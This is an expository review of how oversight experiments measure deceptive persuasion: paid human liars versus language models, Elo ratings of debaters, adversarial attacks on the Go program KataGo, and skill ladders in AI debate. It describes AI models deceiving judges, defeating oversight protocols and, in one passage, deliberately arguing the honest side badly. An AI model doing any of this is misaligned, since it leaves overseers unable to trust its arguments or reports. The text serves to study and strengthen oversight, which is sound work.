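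Bella DePaulo and others had earlier proposed that strong motivation impairs liars, because people who badly want to be believed control their words but give themselves away through voice and manner. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, *Cues to Deception*, partly supports this. Cues to lying were generally faint, but they were more pronounced when the liar was motivated to succeed, especially when the motive concerned the liar's identity rather than money. Competing for a place on a leaderboard could therefore make liars easier to detect than competing for cash would.

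The 2006 meta-analysis found that people who are motivated to be believed appear deceptive. This doesn't necessarily make their lies easier to detect. If honest people also look deceptive under pressure, a judge who grows suspicious of everyone will catch more lies but reject more truths, and may be no better at telling them apart. Researchers still dispute whether motivation mainly makes lies easier to detect or makes liars and honest people alike look deceptive.

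Typed debates hide the voice and face, so much of the impairment may disappear. Some may remain in the writing as irritation or overstatement. The advice from Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions included hiding one's frustration, whether as a judge or a debater.

Researchers also dispute what makes a lie succeed. In a second meta-analysis (2008), Bond and DePaulo examined 247 samples and found that judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation below one percentage point after correction for measurement error. Liars differed much more, and the outcome depended more on the liar's credibility than on any other individual difference. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) tested judges in a native and a foreign language and also found no individual differences in detection.

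*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* challenges the other half of the claim, that accuracy depends on who is speaking. Earlier studies had not separated the liar from the lie, so one convincing message could make its author look like a gifted deceiver. This study used several messages from each person and more than 45,000 judgments, and its analysis did not support the claim. The result is compatible with what Law and colleagues found, because judges may be much alike whether the differences are between liars or between lies.

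If some people are generally good liars, researchers running an oversight experiment should spend their budget on finding them and paying them well. If success depends mostly on the individual lie, they would do better to collect many lies about the same question and keep the ones that work. Either way, they need to see each person lie several times before calling that person a strong deceiver.

### Paid persuaders against a language model

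Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to argue for wrong answers and compared them with a model doing the same. The study first appeared under a different title with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz mixed trivia, questions with one made-up option, and short-term forecasts. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

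| | Human persuaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Drop in accuracy caused by deception | 7.8 points | 15.1 points |

The drop in accuracy is the better measure of deception, because people who took the quiz alone were also wrong about 30% of the time. The model lowered accuracy about twice as much as the paid humans did. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the humans had (34.7% against 28.2% on the question types common to both studies), but the human figure came from the first study.

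Liu, Salvi and colleagues describe their human persuaders as a motivated, effortful baseline. Each persuader received £5, and the 50 most persuasive received another £10. The bonus averaged £1.41 across the 354 persuaders competing for it. The study had no group of unpaid persuaders, so it can't show whether the bonus changed anything.

The chat logs suggest that paying the human persuaders achieved little. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude, although each chat lasted at least two minutes. One persuader, assigned to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, invented a ship called the *Terrier* and claimed to have read Darwin's letters. Another, arguing that Luther was the reformer's first name, said the answer was true and offered almost nothing in support. Typing speed and the three-minute limit on each question explain some of the brevity. Length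 may not be the main reason for Claude's advantage. When an analysis tested several features of the messages together, only the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" significantly accounted for part of that advantage.

How well models compare with people depends heavily on the people and the task. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between the two (a standardised difference of 0.02), but results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried much harder to get people to perform at their best. Persuaders tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The table shows how far each group moved agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat.

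| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Live practice | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8 per conversation | 3 hours | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 1.5 hours | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
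| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | Same prizes, plus about £10 per conversation | 7 hours | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The better-paid groups were more persuasive, but we can't attribute this to pay because they also had other advantages. The tournament winners had been selected over four rounds and had practised. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.

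Coaching gives a cleaner comparison, because the debaters and the incentive scheme stayed the same. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited its messages to about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed apparently held the debaters back more than motivation did, since no bonus could have enabled them to write 294 words in under a second.

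The experiment doesn't measure lying, because it used policy opinions with no answer marked as correct and had no opponent to reply. But it suggests that offering human debaters a large prize gives weak evidence about how much harm a current model could do in the same role.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, returned to questions with right answers, mostly in physics, probability and logic. Participants followed a model's advice 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65%. Advisors struggled to maintain some false positions coherently, and better pay may not fix this because the problem is skill.

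### What to report about pay

A paper that says only "we incentivised participants" leaves out most of what readers need to know, including how large the bonus was, per success and relative to the basic wage, and what participants had to do to earn it. The size matters because a token bonus can be worse than none. Paying for each deceived judge rewards the outcome that a study of wrong verdicts measures, whereas a log score rewards caution. A prize for the top few gives participants who expect to finish in the middle little reason to try.

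Papers should also report whether the dishonest role pays as well as the honest one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues based persuaders' bonuses on their total successes across both roles, so the random draw of true and false answers could decide who got a bonus. At the average success rates, a persuader who drew seven true answers and three false ones could expect about seven successes, compared with about five for a persuader who drew three true and seven false.

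Equal pay per win does not guarantee equal effort either. At the win rates in the student debates, a £10 prize would be worth £8.40 on average to the honest debater and £1.60 to the liar. Each side's incentive to work depends on how much an extra half-hour would raise its chances of winning. If the liar's chances barely move, the liar has little reason to put in the time. Paying more for a win with the wrong answer, as Parrish and colleagues did in their single-turn study, may give the liar more reason to work.

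The same description should also include the practice and feedback that both the liar and the judge received. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, but 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The same liar therefore looks much weaker in an experiment that gives its judges this feedback.

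Researchers could test whether pay matters by randomly varying the bonus. If liars offered £20 per deceived judge succeed no more often than liars offered £2, either the larger bonus did not make them try harder or trying harder did not help. Records of how long each liar worked and how many drafts they discarded would help distinguish these explanations.

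## Elo-style ratings of persuasive skill

An Elo rating measures a dishonest debater's persuasive skill by results, whereas hours worked and drafts discarded show only how hard the debater tried. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Researchers can rate debaters the same way, counting a win for a debater when the judge picks the answer that debater was defending.

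### How researchers build a rating

If two debaters have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that debater 1 wins is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

The formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength *s*. Player 1 beats player 2 with probability *s*<sub>1</sub> / (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>), and setting *s* = 10<sup>*E*/400</sup> turns this into the Elo formula. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) explains that adjusting ratings after each game, as in chess, is usually understood as a way of estimating this model step by step. Researchers who already have all the results can fit all the ratings at once.

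Elo-style ratings assume that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. This lets a tournament compare two debaters who never meet, but the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) rated 20 debaters that argued about the QuALITY stories before a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters were built from four language models with various settings. Many used best-of-N, in which a model writes N candidate arguments and a scoring model picks the most persuasive one.

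Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair debated all 291 questions twice, swapping sides. The judge also read each debate twice, once with each order of the answers, because model judges tend to favour the answer in one position. To avoid the expense of playing all 190 possible pairs, the team ran a Swiss tournament, which pairs players of similar standing in each round and needed only 40 matches. They chose the ratings that minimised the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. TrueSkill, another rating system, produced the same ranking.

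Even random verdicts would produce a ranking, so *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* uses a statistical test to check whether the fitted ratings explain the results better than coin flips would.

A rating measures how persuasive a model is with a particular prompt and settings. When Khan and colleagues let debaters think in a hidden scratchpad before writing, ratings rose for both models they tested this way. A low rating may therefore be due to a poor prompt rather than the model's inability to lie well.

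### Three ratings for one debater

A debater's aggregate rating comes from its win rates averaged over both sides, so it mixes skill at defending the truth with skill at defending falsehoods. To separate them, Khan and colleagues also treated each debater as two players, one that argues only for correct answers and one that argues only for incorrect ones. These have a correct-side rating, *E*<sup>C</sup>, and an incorrect-side rating, *E*<sup>I</sup>. When debater 1 has the correct answer, it beats debater 2 with probability

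1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub><sup>I</sup> − *E*<sub>1</sub><sup>C</sup>)/400</sup>).

One side always has the correct answer, so two liars never face each other, and incorrect-side ratings are based on how liars do against honest opponents. If one liar's rating is 100 points higher than another's, its odds of beating any given honest opponent are about 1.8 times as high.

Only the incorrect-side rating measures how persuasive the dishonest side is, as an example with three invented models shows. When a model debates a copy of itself (self-play), the gap between its correct-side and incorrect-side ratings predicts the judge's accuracy.

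| Model | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Judge accuracy in self-play | How often its lies beat A's honest side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −50 | 64% | 36% |
| B | 250 | −50 | 85% | 36% |
| C | 250 | 150 | 64% | 64% |

Debater B is better than debater A at arguing the honest side but no better at lying. If they debate each other and swap sides, B wins 60% of the time, which puts its aggregate rating about 74 points above A's. Judge accuracy in self-play rises from 64% with A to 85% with B because B argues the honest side better, so the rise is not evidence that debate gets better as deceivers get stronger.

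Model C lies much better than Model A. Its self-play accuracy is the same only because its honest side has improved by the same amount, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher aggregate ratings. To tell whether the dishonest debaters were stronger, readers need the ratings for the incorrect side. The team emphasised the aggregate because they wanted a measure that needs no answer key and so works on questions nobody can check. Oversight experiments normally have an answer key, so researchers can report each side's ratings separately.

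Ratings do expose a dishonest side that is weak because it concedes. The models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, even when told not to, which made the judge's task trivial and raised accuracy. When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect debater its own prompt with tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. A debater that concedes loses the match, which lowers its incorrect-side rating, so the team chose debater prompts by rating rather than accuracy.

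### A scale with no fixed point

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so researchers have to fix one player's rating arbitrarily. Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1 to zero. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates models by having them challenge each other with puzzles, sets the alphabetically first model to 1,000.

The scale also has no upper limit. The best liar in a pool of poor ones still gets the highest incorrect-side rating, and that rating does not measure how far the liar falls short of a best response.

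Researchers can anchor a rating scale to players of known strength, but long chains of comparison are unreliable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried to rate a replica of the Go program AlphaZero on the scale used for human professionals. The replica had no recorded games against people, so they estimated its rating through weaker programs. Using GnuGo as the link gave 3,174, roughly 300th in the world, while using Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much computation Pachi used per move. The top human had a rating of 3,845. Under the Elo formula, a player with the highest of the three estimates would beat one with the lowest about 97% of the time.

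Part of the problem was that some of the gaps were too large to measure by playing a few hundred games. AlphaZero was rated 1,868 points above one version of Pachi, which implies that it would lose about one game in 47,000.

A debate tournament could include skilled people, such as the student debaters of 2023. A rating above theirs would at least mean that a model lies better than they do. The comparison would be most precise if the students won a substantial share of their matches.

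### Dependence on the judge and the pool

A debater's rating also depends on the judge. Suppose one debater leads another by 200 points and wins 76% of their debates. If the judge instead guesses at random in half of the debates, the win rate falls to 63% and the lead shrinks to about 92 points, although neither debater has changed. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues had weaker models judge the same matches, the ratings were closer together than with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

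Debaters' rank order can also change with the judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth among the 20 debaters when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. GPT-4-Turbo was also the scoring model that picked the arguments, so best-of-N had selected them to suit that judge in particular.

Some of those tastes have little to do with good argument. In a smaller tournament, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length, so they accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words in the main tournament. Without such a limit, a high incorrect-side rating might only mean that a debater writes long arguments, which may not persuade a person.

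Human judges seem to respond differently than model judges do. People reached very similar verdicts when shown arguments by two lower-rated debaters, although the debaters' ratings, 79 and −60, were 139 points apart. The leading debater, rated 141, was only 62 points above the better of the two but persuaded people noticeably more often when it argued alone. A rating from model judges is therefore weak evidence of how well a debater deceives people.

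Researchers need to rate models on the task itself because general ability doesn't reliably predict persuasive skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives each model separate ratings as the overseer and as the side trying to defeat oversight. In its debate experiments, models with higher general ratings were better judges but not better debaters. The newest model in a study therefore may not be the best at arguing for the dishonest side.

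The ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. In the first round of Khan and colleagues' tournament, eight of the ten matches were between versions of the same model with different settings. Swiss pairing gives precise comparisons between such similar debaters, but fewer matches determine the rating gap between model families. No debater in the pool had been trained to beat the others, so the ratings cannot reflect strategies that only such training would find.

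### Weak players that beat strong ones

A single number can't describe non-transitive results, in which players beat each other in a circle. If three people play rock-paper-scissors and one always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, each wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in games whose outcome is certain.

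*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* shows that real games depart from the Bradley-Terry model too. Elo ratings still often predicted results better than more complicated models when each player had few games, but they did worse when each player had many. Ratings can therefore predict ordinary matches well, but an oversight experiment also has to account for the unusual match in which a particular lie fools a particular judge.

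Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They estimated its rating at about 4,500 with a moderate amount of search, over 600 points above the best human's, "assuming Elo transitivity". They then trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its output on any position but had no access to its weights.

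The first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team blocked this tactic with a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. They then trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

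This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, enough for KataGo to play far beyond human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs beat the adversary easily. If an amateur is 2,000 points below KataGo, the formula gives anyone weaker than the amateur a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of beating KataGo. The error comes from the assumption that odds multiply, and more ordinary games would not have corrected it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. After they found it, a Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

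In a debate experiment, the honest debater and the judge together are in KataGo's position. They may defeat every liar in a tournament and still lose to a strategy that none of those liars used. The debater who finds that strategy may have a mediocre rating, because it fails against other opponents and judges. Picking the highest-rated liar for the experiment can therefore leave out the most dangerous one.

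### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Soon the original adversary won none of 50 games against a newer network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

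Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was longer training on ring positions, which later KataGo networks had received. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. Newly trained attackers overcame all three.

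| Defence | Search by the defender (visits per move) | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, longer-trained attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games had found a new trick that gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. The others used variations on the ring, which people can easily defend against once they know the idea.

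After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the earlier attackers, so a test against those attackers alone would have suggested that the repair had worked. But a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

The defences did make attacks harder. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research, another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The difficulty of finding a successful attack was thus more informative than the record against old attackers, and it can be used the same way in an oversight experiment.

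Go favours attackers in that they can practise many times against an opponent that doesn't adapt. The ring adversary trained for about a million games against a series of increasingly strong versions of KataGo, each frozen so that it could not learn from its losses. Nobody could practise that often against a human judge, but a debater could against a model, and many oversight experiments use a model as the judge.

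### Agent score difference

Consultants have no opponents, so Elo ratings do not apply to them directly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that works with or without an opponent. They run a protocol twice on the same question. In one run the more capable model, the agent, argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a final probability *p*<sub>T</sub>. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability *p*<sub>F</sub>. The agent score difference is

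log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>.

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. A positive difference means that an agent that wants to be believed does better by telling the truth.

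Judge accuracy can be high even without any such incentive. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a protocol in which it picks an answer and the judge always believes it would have high accuracy but provide no oversight. The agent score difference would be zero, because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

The experiment used 100 school-level maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The agents were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The team replaced logarithms with Brier scores to avoid infinite values when a probability is zero. Under their formula, the difference is then 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>), which is at most 2.

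| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than giving the judge no help. Consultancy did far worse than no help. A judge who could question a lone advocate was easier to mislead than one who read a single argument, which suggests that the consultants used the conversation to persuade the judge. Consultancy therefore seems to be an easy baseline for debate to beat, at least with this judge.

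The measure shows how far a protocol favours truth over lies, but not how good the lies were. A protocol can get a high score because the agent is bad at lying, just as model B's self-play accuracy in the invented example rose although its lies were no better. In the story experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges believed honest consultants more often than lying ones, by about 48 percentage points when the consultants were people and 61 points when they were GPT-4. Consultancy looks safer with GPT-4 only because GPT-4 lied less convincingly. Reporting the two probabilities separately would reveal the problem, since *p*<sub>F</sub> corresponds to the incorrect-side rating.

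Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also measure capability with an expected agent score, which averages an agent's scores for true and false answers, weighted by how often it would choose to argue for each. In debate, agents with higher expected scores also had larger agent score differences. The team takes this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding truth as models improve.

That evidence is weaker than it seems because, when copies of one model debate simultaneously, *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> add to 1 on each question. Both measures therefore depend on the same number and tend to move together. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by rating debaters in matches against other debaters and then measuring judge accuracy in self-play on separate questions.

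Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume current models can imitate a deceiver reasonably well when told to argue for a false answer. They averaged over questions but recommend that later studies examine a protocol's worst scores, because a single successful deception could cause a catastrophe.

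## Skill ladders: does the result survive stronger deceivers?

A protocol that withstands one dishonest side may fail against a stronger one. A skill ladder tests this by running the same protocol against a series of increasingly strong dishonest sides, much as a dose-response test in toxicology gives groups of animals increasing doses of a chemical. If the protocol holds at every level, that is better evidence that it works than success at a single level, provided the dishonest sides really did get stronger.

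A skill ladder varies the liar's skill and measures the judge's error rate. If accuracy falls as liars get better, the protocol is less effective against stronger liars, and the ladder shows roughly where it stops being useful. If accuracy holds steady, the protocol may be robust, but the liars may also be too similar in skill, or the judge may be ignoring the arguments. If accuracy rises, something besides the liar must have improved, because with the judge, the questions and the honest opponent held fixed, a liar who succeeds more often produces more wrong verdicts by definition.

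Accuracy rose in the best-known ladders, so it matters what else changed from rung to rung.

### How researchers make the rungs

The simplest way to get a stronger debater is to use a more capable model. In Khan and colleagues' tournament of 20 debaters, the choice of underlying model predicted a debater's rating better than any technique added to it.

Varying *N* in best-of-*N* sampling gives several skill levels from one model. If the scoring model ranks arguments perfectly, the best of *N* candidates falls on average at the *N*/(*N* + 1) quantile of the arguments the model writes. That is the 80th percentile for 4 candidates, the 94th for 16 and the 97th for 32, so each doubling of *N* raises the percentile by less. Best-of-*N* is also unlikely to find arguments that the model rarely writes. An argument that turns up once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of being among 32 candidates.

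Khan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 8 candidates won 49.1% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 32, so the top rungs were about equally skilled. The team suspected that a more random sampling setting had also held back the larger batch. The scoring model scored each candidate alongside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, so it could not favour lies that would survive a real rebuttal.

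In critique and refinement, a critic model comments on a draft argument and the debater revises it. This made a poor rung on the skill ladder because GPT-4-Turbo with a choice of 16 critiques won only 50.4% of debates against GPT-4-Turbo with none. It also affected the two sides differently, since the critic sometimes asked the lying debater for evidence that did not exist, and the debater then conceded more often. A technique like this can strengthen the honest side while weakening the liar.

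Researchers can also train the debater. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments that winning debaters made in the 2023 student debates. The trained model was rated above the untrained one but below Claude 2.0. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses successive stages of a training run as the rungs of its skill ladder.

### The tournament of 20 debaters

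Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by having each debater face a copy of itself. They used 400 new questions so that a lucky set of questions could not inflate both the debater's rating and the judge's accuracy.

Debaters' aggregate ratings correlated strongly with judge accuracy. With GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and debater, and each argument chosen from 16 candidates, the judge was right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% without debaters. Accuracy also rose with debater ratings when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues call the result "weak evidence" that debate would produce truthful answers under optimal play.

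The skill ladder tested with human judges was shorter. The judges' accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across a series of experiments in which versions of GPT-4 debated, and it was lower with two lower-rated debaters. The experiments used different questions, which could explain part of the difference.

Better use of quotations may explain much of the rise. Weaker debaters more often invented quotations, which the software marked as unverified, while stronger ones used longer, genuine passages. Genuine passages help the honest side most. The judge did much better when Khan and colleagues let debaters submit only quotations, and worse when they allowed only arguments. The honest side also had plenty of room to improve, since the honest debater had chosen its evidence badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

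### Whether the liars improved too

Khan and colleagues plotted the incorrect-side ratings without listing the numbers, but arithmetic on their published win rates shows that the liars improved as well.

Because the debaters swapped sides, a debater's overall win rate *w* is the average of its honest and dishonest win rates. Even if it won every debate in which it had the correct answer, its dishonest win rate must be at least 2*w* − 1. The table applies this bound to the most lopsided matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

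| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's overall win rate | Its lowest possible win rate when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 candidate | 86.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 candidates and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 candidates | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 candidates | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 candidates | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 candidates | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 candidate | 77.4% | 54.8% |

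GPT-3.5-Turbo was better at defending the truth than at lying, so it would win fewer than half of its debates when lying against an honest copy of itself. When GPT-4-Turbo lied against honest GPT-3.5-Turbo, it won at least 64% of debates. Under the Elo formula, GPT-4-Turbo's incorrect-side rating is therefore at least about 100 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The ladder contained better and better liars, and accuracy rose because the honest side improved even more.

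The same figures show that debate can fail when the dishonest debater is the stronger one. When GPT-4-Turbo lied and GPT-3.5-Turbo told the truth, the judge chose the wrong answer at least 64% of the time, which is worse than chance. The judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, so a weak judge doesn't explain the result. The honest debater's poor quoting probably does. When an honest debater can't find or copy the right passage, the judge sees a well-documented case only for the false answer.

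### Smaller gains on other tasks

Kenton and colleagues built a similar ladder across a wider range of tasks, using 128 questions from each of nine question sets. In some sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. The others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The strongest debaters ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of them used the best of four candidate arguments.

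Stronger debaters again raised the judge's accuracy, but by less than in the 2024 tournament. The gain was clearest when the judge could not see the article. In that setting, the honest side's advantage also grew slightly with debating skill. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy changed less, and the honest side's advantage showed no clear trend.

A flat result on those tasks is hard to interpret. When the judge could see all the material, debate improved its accuracy slightly or not at all compared with answering alone. If a judge mostly relies on its own answer, a better liar won't mislead it much and a better honest debater won't help it much, so accuracy would stay flat however much stronger the debaters became.

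The liars also had less plausible answers to defend. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random from the available options, whereas Khan and colleagues used the one that readers had found most tempting. A skilled liar assigned an absurd answer may do no better than a clumsy one, which would lower the strongest liars' scores and narrow the gap between skill levels.

### When both sides climb together

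In both ladders, the researchers measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so each step up strengthened the liar and its honest opponent at once. Later work has kept this design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines judge accuracy as accuracy in a debate between identical copies, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides.

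An example with invented ratings shows how much this can hide. Three models have correct-side ratings of 50, 200 and 350 and incorrect-side ratings of −50, 25 and 100. The table gives the judge's accuracy for every pairing.

| Honest debater | Weak liar | Medium liar | Strong liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | **64%** | 54% | 43% |
| Medium | 81% | **73%** | 64% |
| Strong | 91% | 87% | **81%** |

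Judge accuracy falls from left to right in every row, because a better liar does more harm against any given honest debater. In the top row, it ends below chance. The bold figures, for debates between copies of the same debater, rise from 64% to 81%. Both sides get stronger across those debates, so the rise doesn't show that the protocol works better against stronger liars.

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive with no opponent improving alongside them.

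There is still a good argument for matched sides. Irving and colleagues designed debate as self-play, in which a model trains against itself, so when one debater improves, the other must improve to keep up. If a developer does use two copies of one model, only the bold figures describe debates that will take place, and an experiment with a weak honest debater tests a situation that the protocol excludes.

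This defence depends on the two copies being equally good at their assigned roles. They have the same weights, but training could still make a model better at lying than at exposing lies, particularly if the judge rewards confident stories more than careful corrections. A model could also deliberately argue the honest side badly so that a false answer wins. A matched ladder built from models that try equally hard on both sides would not detect either problem.

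The honest side's strength can determine results even when nobody lies. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in only the three most capable of their five pairings. Arranged as a ladder, the five would seem to show that debate holds up as models get stronger, but none of the pairings includes a deliberate deceiver.

A cleaner test isolates the liar's contribution by keeping the honest debater fixed and strengthening only the liar. The result still depends on which honest debater the researchers choose. Even a mediocre liar beats a weak honest debater, and liars of several skill levels may all look harmless against an excellent one. Testing every combination of honest and lying debater is therefore better, and it need not take much extra work. Five debaters give 25 combinations, and a tournament in which every debater meets every other in both roles already produces 20 of them. Researchers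 only have to report which debater was lying in each match.

### A stronger liar against a weaker critic

Few experiments have deliberately given the deceiver the better model. Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes did so in a small hackathon project, described in a forum post. A 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 wrote programs, some with a hidden flaw, and defended them in a debate against an 8-billion-parameter version. Another copy of the small model judged. For comparison, the small model also inspected the programs without a debate.

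Only 73 of the 300 programs ran, and 34 of those contained a hidden flaw. Debate caught 14 of the 34, and inspection caught 24. Kraak and colleagues conclude that debate can help a more capable deceiver.

The figures for the clean programs undermine that conclusion. Inspection flagged 28 of the 39 clean programs (72%), almost the same share as for the flawed programs (71%). It caught more flaws than debate because it flagged most programs, whether or not they were flawed. Debate distinguished them only slightly better, flagging 41% of the flawed programs and 36% of the clean ones. The small model apparently couldn't tell flawed code from clean code under either procedure, so a persuasive liar could do little to reduce its accuracy. The project also had no condition with the large model on both sides, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of debate itself. Kraak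 and colleagues list that condition as a next step.

The mismatched pairs in Khan and colleagues' tournament are stronger evidence that unequal debaters are dangerous, because each win rate comes from several hundred debates. However, the team ran the matches only to calculate ratings.

### Houdinis and Guards

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the overseer the Guard and the side that tries to defeat oversight the Houdini. The researchers plotted each model's rating in each role against its general ability. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

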